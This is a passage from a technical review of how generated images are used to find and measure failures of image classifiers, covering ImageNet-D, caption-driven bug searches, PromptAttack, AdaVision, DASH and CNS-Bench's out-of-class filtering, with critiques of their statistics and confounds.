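A third case, AdVQA, consists of questions that people wrote about images to fool a model. Two other people saw each question with the model's answer and judged whether the answer was right and whether the question was valid. Annotators disagree about the answers to 10.5% of the questions, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2, an ordinary set of questions about images. Guo suggests that these checks removed the ambiguous questions, but he proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

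The audit needs independent checking. Guo plans to release the code and data later. AI coding agents designed and ran the experiments under his direction. In a control test, the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels. The counts on ImageNet's validation photographs are the most reliable results because they don't depend on the volunteer.

### What ImageNet-D's workers checked

Graduate students made a first pass over the mined images in ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues then used paid workers to assess the labels. The workers saw the name of the class with a short definition (for a chair, "a type of seat, typically designed for one person") and answered two questions about each image:

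1. Can you recognize the desired object? A note warned that it might have a rare background, texture, material or style.
2. Can the object in the image be used as the desired object?

According to the paper, a yes to either question was enough. Ten workers judged each image. Each task contained up to 20 images, including hidden tests, or "sentinels". One was an image that several models had classified correctly, and another showed a different object, such as a ladle when the class was "chair". Two more images appeared twice to check whether the worker answered consistently. If a worker failed any of these tests, Zhang and colleagues discarded all the answers from that task. They report 91.09% agreement on a sample of ImageNet-D images.

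The sentinels are good at catching people who click at random. They are less useful for checking how workers judge close calls, because hardly anyone mistakes a ladle for a chair, and a stool would have been a better test. The first question also names the object and warns the worker to expect something odd, which makes it easy to say yes to a doubtful shape. Someone who had to name the object without help might answer differently.

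The second question, about use, widens the class. A bucket can be used as a bin and a mug as a vase, but a photograph of a mug doesn't belong in ImageNet's vase class. Zhang and colleagues had a reason to ask about use, since an object in a strange material may be hard to recognize by its looks. But if an image is included because its object could serve as a vase, it differs from ImageNet's vases in more than the intended shift. An empty plate would also pass both questions.

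The workers also weren't asked to judge the surrogates' answers. A deep ladle can be used to measure liquid, so "measuring cup" could be as reasonable an answer as "ladle". AdVQA's validators judged the model's answer as well as the question, and doing the same here would have shown how many failures were defensible answers. Neither question covered whether the requested background, texture or material was in the picture.

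Zhang and colleagues don't explain exactly how they calculated the agreement. If it means that 8.9% of the images (about 430 of 4,835) don't show their class, removing them would raise CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy from 21.9% to at most 24.0%. Images that the workers could recognize as out of class therefore explain very little of the low scores. The questions the workers answered could not reveal the other kind of mismatch, in which the object fits the class name but looks unlike the objects in ImageNet.

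### Training on the easy images

Zhang and colleagues also used the generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly to train a model. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on ImageNet plus 111,098 of these "easy" images. For comparison, they trained another copy with the same number of extra ImageNet photographs, spread over the classes in the same way.

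| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
| Easy generated images | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

Training on the easy images more than tripled accuracy on ImageNet-D. The researchers suggest that training on varied combinations of objects and settings makes a network more robust. If so, the network learned to recognize a backpack regardless of its setting or material.

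The network may instead have learned what Stable Diffusion's backpacks look like. The easy images and the test images came from the same generator and the same kinds of prompt, so the network could learn the generator's class definitions and general visual style. It could also learn the particular backgrounds in the test, which would help on ImageNet-D without making it robust to new ones.

ObjectNet consists of real photographs in varied settings, so results on it can partly distinguish these. The network trained on generated images beat the one trained on extra photographs by 1.3 points there, despite being 3.2 points worse on ImageNet. This is some evidence of a real gain in robustness, but the same two networks differed by 17.5 points on ImageNet-D, so most of the improvement there appears to be specific to the generated images or their settings.

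The comparison also slightly favours the generated images. Both networks had all of ImageNet in their training data, so the extra photographs were presumably repeats, while the generated images were all new.

A network trained on plain generated images, with no requested background, texture or material, would help settle the question. If it also reached about 28% on ImageNet-D, learning the generator's objects and style would be enough to explain the gain. If it stayed near 10%, the varied backgrounds, textures and materials in the training images would have to be responsible.

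## Searching for a classifier's failures with an image generator

ImageNet* and ImageNet-D test shifts that researchers listed in advance, so they miss any failure outside the list. A search method instead looks for descriptions, such as "a fly on a flower", whose generated images a classifier gets wrong unusually often. Anyone can test a description on new pictures, including photographs, which is an advantage over a mined set of hard images. But a classifier also fails when the generator draws the wrong object, so the search can find the generator's mistakes instead of the classifier's.

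### From failed images to a caption

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, combined two existing models into an automatic search. Imagen generates the images, and Flamingo writes captions for them. To test a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the program works as follows:

1. Imagen generates images from a prompt that contains only the class and its WordNet parent, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
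2. The program collects the images that the classifier gets wrong. It ignores near misses, counting an error only if the classifier's top three labels include neither the right class nor another class with the same parent.
3. It groups the errors by wrong label and by visual similarity.
4. Flamingo captions the images in each group, and the program combines the sentences that best fit the whole group. Every caption begins with the original prompt, so it always names the class.
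5. Imagen generates new images from the caption, and the program compares their error rate with that of the plain prompt.
6. The program shortens the caption by testing each sentence alone and then dropping adjectives.

Step 5 avoids the main problem with mined test sets, because the program measures the error rate on new images that it did not select for being hard.

The researchers chose three classes, and for each one a wrong label to investigate.

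| Class | Sentence the search added | Wrong label | Share given that wrong label | Share with any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | It is on a flower | Bee | 0.0014% → 0.72% | 0.48% → 4.11% |
| Crayfish | It is in a net | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% → 1.73% | 0.93% → 6.31% |
| Persian cat | The background is green | Snow leopard | 0.00022% → 0.0032% | 0.11% → 0.64% |

Putting the fly on a flower made the classifier about 500 times as likely to call it a bee, but the increase is that large mainly because the mistake was so rare to begin with. It took 1.4 million generated images of plain flies to find 20 that the classifier called bees. Even on flowers, it called fewer than one fly in a hundred a bee.

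These error rates are far lower than on real photographs. On ImageNet's test images, the classifier fails on 8% of flies, 18% of crayfish and 16% of Persian cats. The base gap is therefore negative for all three classes, and Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen generates unusually typical examples. The search uses only errors on these easy images, so it can miss failures in settings that Imagen rarely generates unless prompted. When the researchers themselves prompted Imagen for Persian cats in snow, the classifier predicted "snow leopard" five times as often as it did with the green background that the search had found.

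Imagen also gets some proportions badly wrong. About 9% of the crayfish it generated from a plain prompt were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 real crayfish. If the classifier had trouble with blue crayfish, the search would greatly exaggerate how much that matters.

### How a search rewards the wrong picture

Let q be the share of a description's images that are out-of-class, and e the classifier's error rate on the rest. The classifier "fails" on nearly every out-of-class image, so

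measured failure rate ≈ q + (1 − q) × e

In an invented example, one description gives 2% out-of-class images and a true error rate of 10%, for a measured rate of about 12%. Another gives 30% out-of-class images and a true error rate of 2%, for a measured rate of about 31%. The search ranks the second description far above the first, although the classifier rarely misclassifies its in-class images. With thousands of descriptions to choose from, a few that the generator can't draw may fill the top of the list. Generating more images doesn't help, because the new ones are out of class about as often.

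To measure how often Imagen generates the wrong object, Wiles and colleagues generated ten images for each of 200 classes. Of these images, 3.95% did not show the right class, and 1.45% showed something from the wrong WordNet family, which the search would probably count as a classifier error. These rates are good for a generator, but 1.45% is higher than the classifier's error rate on plain prompts for any of the three classes, and twice the rate at which it mistook flies on flowers for bees. The average is a poor guide to Imagen's error rate for flies, since some classes are much worse than others. For example, Imagen consistently misrepresented porcupines.

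The check also used only plain prompts, and longer captions give the generator more chances to go wrong. In one example the researchers show, the caption asked for a saltshaker with a lemon slice on its side, but the image has a lemon and no saltshaker. They do not report how many of the images made from captions the search found were out of class.

The paper's results with other classifiers are indirect evidence that Imagen rarely drew bees when asked for flies. ViT-B/8, a stronger network, labeled only 0.0027% of the flies on flowers as bees, compared with 0.72% for the ResNet-50. If Imagen had often drawn bees by mistake, ViT-B/8 should have recognized many of them. The top-three rule weakens this argument a little, since a bee drawn by mistake would not count as an error if ViT-B/8 ranked "fly" second, but the rule is unlikely to have hidden nearly all such bees.

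Some of the other discoveries are more doubtful. With the caption "there are seats in the foreground", the classifier labeled 3% of the airliners as minibuses. That caption may produce pictures of the cabin, and recognizing an airliner from its cabin is a different task from recognizing one from outside. With "it is white and fluffy", the classifier labeled 42% of the feather boas as Maltese dogs, but without looking at the images one can't rule out that some of them showed a dog.

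### Testing the captions on photographs

Wiles and colleagues used Google Image Search to find 30 photographs for each of "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net". The classifier labelled two flies as bees, both in the flower group, and four crayfish as chainlink fences, all in the net group. If flowers made no difference, both bee errors would still fall in the flower group about one time in four. If nets made no difference, all four fence errors would fall in the net group about one time in 18, so the evidence for an effect is stronger for nets than for flowers.

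They ran a larger test on 36 further failures from the search, using up to 100 photographs for each prompt and five ResNet-50s trained from different random starting points. In six of the 36, the expected mistake became more common with the added description. The table shows four of these. The other two were scorpions on a hand (mistaken for crayfish) and jeeps in snow (mistaken for snowplows).

| Class → wrong label | Added description | Rate on Imagen's images | Rate on photographs |
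|---|---|---|---|
| Robin → hummingbird | Flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.1% → 10.3% |
| African chameleon → agama | Orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.7% → 4.4% |
| Lighthouse → submarine | On a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.4% → 2.7% |
| Lighter → candle | With a flame coming out | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.7% → 2.6% |

The robin is the most convincing case, because the rates for flying birds are similar in generated images and photographs. For the lighter, the mistake is 16 times as common on Imagen's images as on photographs, so the rate on generated images would be a poor predictor of the rate on photographs.

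In the other 30 cases, the expected mistake never occurred on photographs, with or without the added description. The researchers suggest that they had too few images to see it. This is plausible for about half of the cases, where the mistake rate on Imagen's images was below 2%. But in eight of the 30, the rate was above 5%, and at that rate the chance of seeing no mistakes in 100 photographs is less than 1%. In the most extreme case, the classifier labeled 75% of Imagen's images of a white envelope with a red dot as a ping-pong ball.

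Several things could explain why these failures did not recur. Google may not have returned envelopes with a red dot, in which case the photographs never tested the description. The mistake may have been peculiar to the original network. Or Imagen's images may have contained something that photographs of envelopes don't, such as a red and white ball. Someone would have to look through both sets of images to find out. Six of the 36 failures were confirmed, but the other 30 are not necessarily false.

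### Searching combinations of attributes

A search that starts from a classifier's errors depends on which images the generator happens to produce. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) instead start from a list of attributes and use a program, PromptAttack, to work through the combinations. The attributes for minivans were viewpoint (4 values), size (4), colour (13), weather (6) and background (15). Each subgroup combines one value of each, as in "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest".

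There are 4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 subgroups, which would require about 300,000 images at 16 per subgroup. To reduce this number, the researchers used combinatorial testing, choosing subgroups so that, for any three attributes, every combination of values appears at least once. For example, a prompt for a small orange minivan seen from the rear in a snowy forest covers ten such combinations, including "small, orange, snowy" and "rear, orange, forest". The method needed 1,230 subgroups, or about 20,000 images. This is close to the minimum, because colour, weather and background alone have 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 combinations, and each needs its own prompt. However, the search may miss a failure that requires four or five particular values together.

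Naming the attributes in the prompt greatly improves coverage. In a test with 100 kinds of car, Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 images from "an image of a car" and another 40,000 from prompts that named each kind equally often. The rarest kind made up less than 0.01% of the first set, while every kind made up at least 0.5% of the second. They identified the kinds with CLIP, and its labels matched the prompts about 89% of the time.

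Their definition of a systematic error allows for out-of-class images. For each subgroup z, the quantity of interest is

R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)

R_f(z) is the classifier's average loss, and R_B(z) is the loss that even a perfect classifier would have, because some images don't clearly show the class. Subtracting R_B(z) from R_f(z) would solve the problem, but measuring R_B(z) requires knowing what each image shows. Metzen and colleagues therefore assume that it is close to zero. To make this more likely, they give the word "minivan" 1.5 times its normal weight in the prompt and leave out wrong labels that could understandably be confused with "minivan".

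They also rank subgroups by the median score of the 16 images instead of the average. Suppose the classifier gives a snowplow probability of 95% to five images that show snowplows and 2% to the other 11, which show minivans. The average is 31%, but the median is still 2%. This works as long as fewer than half of the images show the wrong class. If most of them do, the researchers acknowledge that the search may report a false error. They say only a check such as human review could reliably catch these cases, although they believe adjusting the prompts was enough for the subjects they tested.

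PromptAttack was tested on a classifier built from CLIP to distinguish cars from trucks and rigged to fail on one subgroup of cars, such as those of a certain colour and type in a forest. The test was repeated for 20 subgroups. With 16 images per subgroup, PromptAttack ranked the rigged one at or near the top. It did worse with two later versions of Stable Diffusion than with version 1.5, because in their images the car's colour spilled into the background. The test shows that the search can find a failure when the generated images match the prompt, but it doesn't show that the failures it finds also occur in photographs.

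### The orange minivan in the snow

In PromptAttack's clearest finding, VGG16, an older network, mistook a small orange minivan in a snowy forest for a snowplow in 25% of images. A vision transformer made the same mistake in 300 of 1,000 images, although it recognized the minivan when only one attribute changed at a time. A benchmark that tests snow, colour and viewpoint separately would therefore have missed this failure.

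ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, labelled only 1% of the same images "snowplow", which Metzen and colleagues take as indirect evidence that the images show minivans. The argument is sound here, since a good classifier would have recognized snowplows if Stable Diffusion had drawn them in a quarter of the images. But it only works when classifiers disagree. For the wrong label "pickup", the same description, "front view of minivan in front of sunny people", was the strongest for four of the five networks, including ConvNeXt-B, whose median pickup probability was 27%. Either the networks share a weakness or some of the vehicles look like pickups, and ConvNeXt-B's predictions don't distinguish between these explanations.

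The researchers also looked for photographs of orange minivans in snow. They searched LAION-5B, a version of LAION with about five billion images, and kept the 16 best matches after checking them by hand. The networks labelled between six and eight of these "snowplow", so the failure also occurs on real photographs. ConvNeXt-B had called only 1% of the generated minivans snowplows, but it did so for six of the 16 photographs. Even with so few photographs, its true rate on pictures like these is probably above 15%, so the photographs must differ from the generated images in some way that affects ConvNeXt-B. The test had no comparison set of ordinary minivan photographs found in the same way, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from the colour, the snow or the viewpoint.

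The descriptions don't always match the images. In notes on their sample images, Metzen and colleagues say that the "rear views" include side views, that the "sunny people" are often missing, and that Stable Diffusion usually rendered "lightning" as good lighting. An engineer who responded to the pickup failure by photographing minivans in front of crowds might be addressing the wrong cause.

### A person confirms each failure

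*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that searches real images instead of generating them. It handles out-of-class images by having a person look at every result that counts. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from LAION-5B. The user then marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. For the next round, the program mixes the topic's CLIP vector with the vectors of up to three images, favouring those that failed, and retrieves images whose vectors are close to the mixture. A language model, GPT-3, suggests new topics.

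This search also moves towards any images that make the classifier fail, including out-of-class ones. The user can remove these with the "off-topic" button, and the program learns from the user's choices to rank similar images lower.

Forty people with training in machine learning tried the tool on several tasks for 15 to 20 minutes. They found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a version that searched only by topic. In one task, the large image classifier ViT-H/14 tended to label pictures of kitchen countertops "microwave", even when they showed a banana and no microwave.

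Gao and colleagues then measured how often the failures recurred. For each of 30 topics for six classes, they labelled 50 images that users had not already seen. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5% of these images, compared with 1.3% of the images retrieved with a plain phrase such as "a photo of a banana". A ResNet-50 failed on 56.9% of the topic images and 15.7% of the plain-phrase images, although users had found the topics by testing only ViT-H/14. ViT-H/14 also failed on 23.3% of a separate set of photographs of these topics from Google Images, so the way CLIP searches LAION-5B does not fully explain the failures. These rates are averages, and failures may have recurred much less in some topics than in others.

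Gao and colleagues point out that their failure rates are orders of magnitude higher than those of Wiles and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from Imagen's easy pictures and from the rule that ignores near misses, so the gap doesn't show that searching with photographs is better by that factor. Photographs do give much stronger evidence for each failure, but they have to exist and CLIP has to find them, which becomes harder as descriptions grow more complex. For example, a picture of an orange minivan seen from behind in a snowy forest is easy to generate but difficult to find with an image search.

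### Later searches

Researchers have since made the search for failures more efficient, which makes it more important to check what the images show. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) uses earlier results to choose which combination of attributes to test next. Nearly all of its images of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night were cartoons, but replacing the rain with snow gave ordinary pictures, so a test of rain against snow for this dog would compare cartoons with photographs.

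Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, steer each image towards an error while the generator is drawing it. They warn that this can change the true class, and try to prevent it by adding a second term to the score that guides the generator:

score = classifier's loss on the wanted class + λ × CLIP similarity to the class name

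The first term pushes the image towards an error, the second keeps it close to the class name, and λ sets the balance between them. The generator also receives a CLIP image vector drawn at random from a distribution fitted to real images of the class, which adds some of the class definition that the name leaves out. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 failed on 71.5% of the resulting images, compared with 65.1% and 12.5% for two earlier methods. Yu and colleagues also report that their images fit the intended classes better than the earlier methods' images do.

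The method's filtering step may work against this by favouring image vectors that resemble mislabelled photographs. To get more failures, the method keeps only vectors that a small network predicts the classifier will get wrong. That network is trained on the classifier's errors on validation images, and in Guo's audit, more than a quarter of the ImageNet validation photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong had wrong labels.

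*DASH* uses a generator to search and photographs as evidence. In this study, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) looked for images in which a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, reports an object that isn't there. The danger is now reversed, because the generator could simply draw the object and make the answer correct. They adjust the generator's input to minimize

−log p("Yes") − log(1 − p(object detected))

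The first term rewards a "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?", and the second penalizes images in which a separate object detector finds a leopard.

The program then uses the finished image only as a search query, to retrieve similar images from a cleaned version of LAION-5B. It keeps those for which the model outputs "yes" but the detector finds nothing, then checks whether the neighbours of these images cause the same mistake. A failure that occurs only in generated images therefore never enters the results. For 380 kinds of object and three models, Augustin and colleagues found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. One model, for example, repeatedly output "yes" for leopards when given pictures of beads. These counts don't show what share of the generated failures recurred in real images, because they include clusters found with ordinary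 text queries, and one generated image can lead to several clusters or none.

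## CNS-Bench and the removal of images that lose their class

Asking an image generator for a dog and then for a dog in the snow usually produces two different dogs in two different scenes. For *CNS-Bench*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, Dünkel and colleagues generated one dog and added snow in steps. If a classifier recognizes the dog at first but fails once the snow is thick, the dog's breed or pose probably isn't the cause. But these steps can also gradually destroy the image of the dog, so the researchers built a filter to remove images that no longer show their class.

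### Six versions of one picture

The benchmark uses Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 100 ImageNet classes. As in ImageNet*, the prompts contain class tokens learned from ImageNet's photographs. For every pair of class and shift, the researchers trained a small adapter with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method behind DataDream. The adapter is a correction to the generator's weights, and a scale s controls its strength:

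adapted weights = original weights + s × correction

At s = 0 the generator works as usual. The published images use scales of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

DataDream's corrections came from photographs, while these come from pairs of prompts, such as "dog" and "dog in heavy snow". Training moves the generator towards

p_adapted(X|c) ∝ p(X|c) × p(X|c₊)^η

Here c is the class, c₊ is the class with the shift, and η is a fixed weight. An image X becomes more likely if it is also a likely picture of the class in heavy snow. The training target comes from Stable Diffusion's predictions for the two prompts, so the adapter can only learn the kind of snow that Stable Diffusion already generates.

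The early denoising steps settle the layout of an image, so Dünkel and colleagues switch the adapter on only after the first 25% of the steps. All six versions start from the same random noise, so they usually show the same object in the same position. Adding "in the snow" to the prompt can rearrange the whole scene, even when the noise is the same. The researchers also tried moving the prompt's encoding gradually from one description to the other. This worked for some classes, but for others it gave unrealistic images or changed the layout.

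Keeping the layout prevents some confounding shifts, such as a kettle moving into the distance when snow is added. But the adapter learns everything that tends to differ between the two prompts. If Stable Diffusion gives dogs thicker coats in the snow, the adapter may thicken their coats too. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each class partly to capture such side effects where they occur in the real world. This is useful for testing how well a classifier recognizes dogs in winter, but it makes it harder to attribute the classifier's errors to the snow alone.

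The scale is also only a loose measure of how much snow there is. In a user study, people could clearly identify the shift in 24% of images at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5, so a classifier that loses no accuracy at scale 1 may have been tested mostly on images without visible snow. When Dünkel and colleagues raised the scale by 0.5, the image's CLIP similarity to the shift increased in only 73% of cases. Scale 2 also doesn't represent the same amount of change for snow as for cartoon style.

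### Failure points

Having several versions of each picture makes it possible to find the point at which a classifier first gets it wrong. The failure point is the smallest scale at which this happens:

failure point = min{s : f(X(s)) ≠ c}

X(s) is the picture at scale s, f is the classifier and c is the correct class. The researchers count the failure points at each scale, which shows whether a classifier degrades slowly or collapses.

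In an invented example, two classifiers are tested on images of the same ten dogs at the five scales above zero. The first fails on one, two, three, four and five dogs as the snow gets heavier. The second fails on none at the two lowest scales and on five at each of the other three. Both average three failures out of ten, but someone choosing a classifier for a place with light snow would prefer the second.

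In the benchmark, failures in snow accumulate gradually, while many of those in cartoon style begin at scale 1.5. The failure point can only be one of the scales that the researchers tested. It also ignores recoveries, so a classifier that misses a dog at scale 1 but recognizes it again at 1.5 still has a failure point of 1.

### The base gap before filtering

Dünkel and colleagues found that using class tokens instead of class names raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted images from 68% to 74% and reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to ImageNet's photographs from 33.8 to 27.1.

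The ResNet-50 in the benchmark scores 80.2% on ImageNet's real validation photographs, so a base gap of about six points remains if the 100 classes are as hard as the other 900. They may be easier, since the researchers generated all 1,000 classes for two of the shifts and found that testing on only the 100 classes had overestimated ResNet-50's initial accuracy. If the 100 classes are easier, the model's accuracy on real photographs of them is probably above 80.2%, and the gap is larger.

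The remaining FID is hard to interpret without a reference, such as the FID between two random halves of ImageNet's photographs. Some of it surely comes from how generated images look, since *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) reports that most classifiers can tell real images from generated ones with over 98% accuracy. The lower FID and higher accuracy suggest that tokens bring the images closer to ImageNet, but neither measures how many classes still have the wrong subtypes or surroundings.

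### A filter with four scores

ImageNet* discards an image if its CLIP similarity to the class name is too low. That score also falls when snow hides half of a dog, so the filter can remove exactly the difficult images that a robustness test needs. Dünkel and colleagues combine four scores:

1. the CLIP similarity between the image and "A picture of a [class]"
2. the CLIP similarity between the image and "A picture of a [class] in [shift]"
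3. the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and for its unshifted version
4. the same comparison with vectors from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without captions

The program removes an image if at least two scores fall below their thresholds. An image of a dog half covered in snow may score low against the plain caption but still match the caption that mentions snow and resemble the original picture. The researchers avoided ImageNet-trained networks in the filter because the benchmark tests such networks.

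CNS-Bench needed images labelled by people to choose and test its filter. It started with 24,000 images of the 100 classes in two shifts, snow and cartoon style. It then removed every base image that had a low CLIP score or was misclassified, along with its shifted versions. This left 2,966 of the original 4,000 images at each scale.

CNS-Bench then accepted an image without human review if a DINOv2 classifier and at least one of three other classifiers labelled it correctly and its CLIP score was high enough. Fourteen graduate students labelled the remaining images, of which there were about 2,700. Two students judged each image as showing the class, some of its properties, or something else. A single vote for "not class" made an image out-of-class.

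| Scale | Images accepted as showing the class (of 2,966) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,955 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2,906 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 2,740 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 2,498 | 15.8% |
| 2.5 | 2,110 | 28.9% |

At the strongest scale, more than a quarter of the images no longer clearly showed their class, even though their base images had all passed the checks.

The researchers compared their filter with one that uses only CLIP's similarity to text.

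| | CLIP text filter | Four-score filter |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-class images removed (true positive rate) | 90% | 88% |
| Good images removed (false positive rate) | 36% | 12% |
| Correct decisions overall | 65% | 88% |

The CLIP filter's three figures are consistent with each other only if few of the test images were out-of-class, probably around 4%. At that rate, 1,000 images would include 40 out-of-class images and 960 in-class ones. The CLIP filter would remove 36 of the out-of-class images and about 346 of the in-class ones, while the four-score filter would remove 35 and about 115. The four-score filter is clearly better, but it still discards about three in-class images for every out-of-class one.

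Dünkel and colleagues set each threshold so that the score alone would catch more than 90% of the out-of-class images. If the four scores missed images independently, over 99% of these images would be caught by at least two scores. The combination catches 88%, so the scores must often miss the same images. This isn't surprising, because three of the four come from CLIP.

The test also covers only snow and cartoon style, 2 of the benchmark's 14 shifts. The researchers seem to have set the thresholds on the same labelled images they used for the test. With so few thresholds to fit, this probably makes the filter look only slightly better than it is. A larger concern is that thresholds that suit snow and cartoons may not suit fog or plush toys.

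### What filtering does to the shift drop

Dünkel and colleagues measured ResNet-50's accuracy at each scale on four versions of the labelled images: unfiltered, filtered with CLIP's text score, filtered with the four scores, and filtered with human labels. Accuracy was much lower on the unfiltered images than on the other three versions. The drop in accuracy was smaller with the CLIP filter than with the human labels, and nearly the same with the four-score filter.

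If ResNet-50 failed on every image that had lost its class, these failures would add up to 29 points to the unfiltered drop at scale 2.5. The CLIP filter removes most of these images, but it also removes many that still show their class when the shift makes the object hard to see, so it leaves out some real failures. ImageNet*'s object filter works in the same way, which suggests that some of that benchmark's absolute impacts are too small.

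The best evidence for the four-score filter is its agreement with the human labels on the shift drop, because that is the figure a benchmark reports. This evidence covers only ResNet-50 on two shifts. It also depends on the assumption that the images the classifiers got right showed the class, since nobody reviewed those images.

### Base images that were wrong from the start

The labelled set contains only base images that passed the initial checks. Dünkel and colleagues wanted to study images that lose their class because of the adapter, and base images that never showed the class would have confused the measurement. The checks were reasonable, but they removed 26% of the base images, including any that a classifier rejected because the generator had drawn the wrong subtype. The filter's 88% therefore measures only how well it catches class loss caused by the shift, and how well it catches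 a class that was wrong before the shift remains untested.

The filter will probably do worse at that, because two of its four scores compare an image with its own unshifted version. If the base image shows an empty plate where ImageNet's plates hold food, the same empty plate in the snow will score well on both. At scale 0, these two scores compare the image with itself and are always perfect, so the filter can remove a base image only if both text scores are too low. An empty plate would probably pass those as well.

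The 100 classes include centipedes but not plates, and Luccioni and Rolnick's experts found many millipedes among ImageNet's centipede photographs. A token learned from similar training photographs could produce millipedes. A classifier trained on the same photographs might label these generated millipedes "centipede" both with and without snow, and none of the four scores would be likely to detect the mismatch.

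Removing the misclassified base images may also make the filter look more accurate on valid images than it is. Some of the discarded images must have been valid but difficult, such as a newt partly hidden by leaves. If snow then covered more of the newt, the filter would be more likely to remove the image by mistake, so the actual false positive rate could be above 12%.

### The finished benchmark

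The researchers generated 420,000 images, 50 for every combination of class, shift and scale, and kept 192,168, or 46%. They kept a picture only if all six of its versions passed the filter. Every scale therefore has the same 32,028 pictures, so no scale can seem milder than the others merely because more of its hard pictures were removed. This improves on ImageNet*, where the snow images and the base images may show different selections of kettles.

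The requirement also favours objects that remain easy to recognize at scale 2.5. If a small dog disappears in the strongest snow, its images are removed at every scale, including those where it was visible but hard to recognize. The benchmark may therefore underestimate the effect of moderate snow. On average, about 23 images remain for each class and shift, which is enough for averages over many classes but gives imprecise results for a single class.

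To check the result, Dünkel and colleagues drew 300 images at random and had two people look at each. They found three out-of-class images, or 1%, and give a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points at one standard deviation. With only three such images, a 95% interval is more informative. It runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 400 to 5,600 images in the whole benchmark.

Each scale would have supplied only about 50 of the 300 images. The check can't rule out that all three errors came from scale 2.5, which would make the rate there about 6%. ResNet-50 loses 18 points between the base images and scale 2.5, so even then out-of-class images could explain only a third of its drop. The seven people who did the check judged the images by class, and they would have had no reason to reject a millipede they took for a centipede.

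The base images left after filtering are much easier than ImageNet's photographs.

| Classifier | Real ImageNet photographs, all classes | Filtered base images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.7% | 87% |
| ResNet-18 | 71.5% | 90% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.8% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 91% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 93% |

Before filtering, ResNet-50 scored 74% on the token images, six points below its score on real photographs. On the filtered base images, it scores 11 points above its score on real photographs. Easier classes may explain a little of this change, but the selection of images must explain most of it. The gap changed sign even though the generator's representation of the classes is no closer to ImageNet's.

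The gaps between classifiers are also smaller on the filtered images. ResNet-50 beats ResNet-18 by almost nine points on real photographs and by one point on the base images. The drops in accuracy measure how snow affects clear, typical objects, but many objects in real photographs are neither clear nor typical.

### Cartoons labelled as comic books

Eight of the 14 shifts are styles, such as cartoons, tattoos and sculptures. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the sudden failures in cartoon style may occur because classifiers choose "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. That answer is partly correct for a comic-style drawing of a dog. The benchmark counts it as a failure to recognize the dog, but the classifier may have recognized the dog and ranked "comic book" slightly higher.

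The four-score filter can't prevent this failure, because the image does show a dog. The failure occurs because the classifier must choose one of 1,000 labels when two of them fit. "Comic book" isn't among the benchmark's 100 classes, so one could exclude that label and count how many of the failures disappear. The plush toy shift may have the same problem, as "teddy" is also an ImageNet class.

A training experiment gives some evidence that the generated styles resemble real ones. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 further on equal parts ImageNet photographs and benchmark images. Its accuracy fell by two points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R, a collection of real pictures of ImageNet classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions. This is a much larger gain on real pictures than Zhang and colleagues got on ObjectNet by training on generated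 images, although the two test sets measure different things. Training another copy on unshifted generated images would show how much of the gain comes from the styles.

CNS-Bench concedes that some failures are not due to the intended shift alone. It attributes the remaining confounders to biases in CLIP's training data and adds that the difference between real and generated images can also bias the results.

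### Comparison with photographs of bad weather

Generated snow may be easier or harder for classifiers to handle than real snow. To find out, Dünkel and colleagues needed real photographs in which the weather was the main unusual feature. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, had collected such photographs for ten kinds of object, including buses, chairs and boats. They searched the web for photographs with unusual shapes, textures, surroundings or weather, then removed by hand any that had more than one of these changes.

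Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs and tested it on 500 photographs of bad weather. They used CLIP to sort the test photographs by type of weather.

| Weather | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7% |
| All | 500 | 68.4% |

They also generated images of the ten kinds of object with snow, rain and fog at scales up to 3. The same network scored about 95% on these images up to scale 1.5. Its accuracy began to fall at scale 2, most in fog, but remained higher than on the photographs. We can't confirm from the photographs that fog is the worst, because 15 correct out of 24 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

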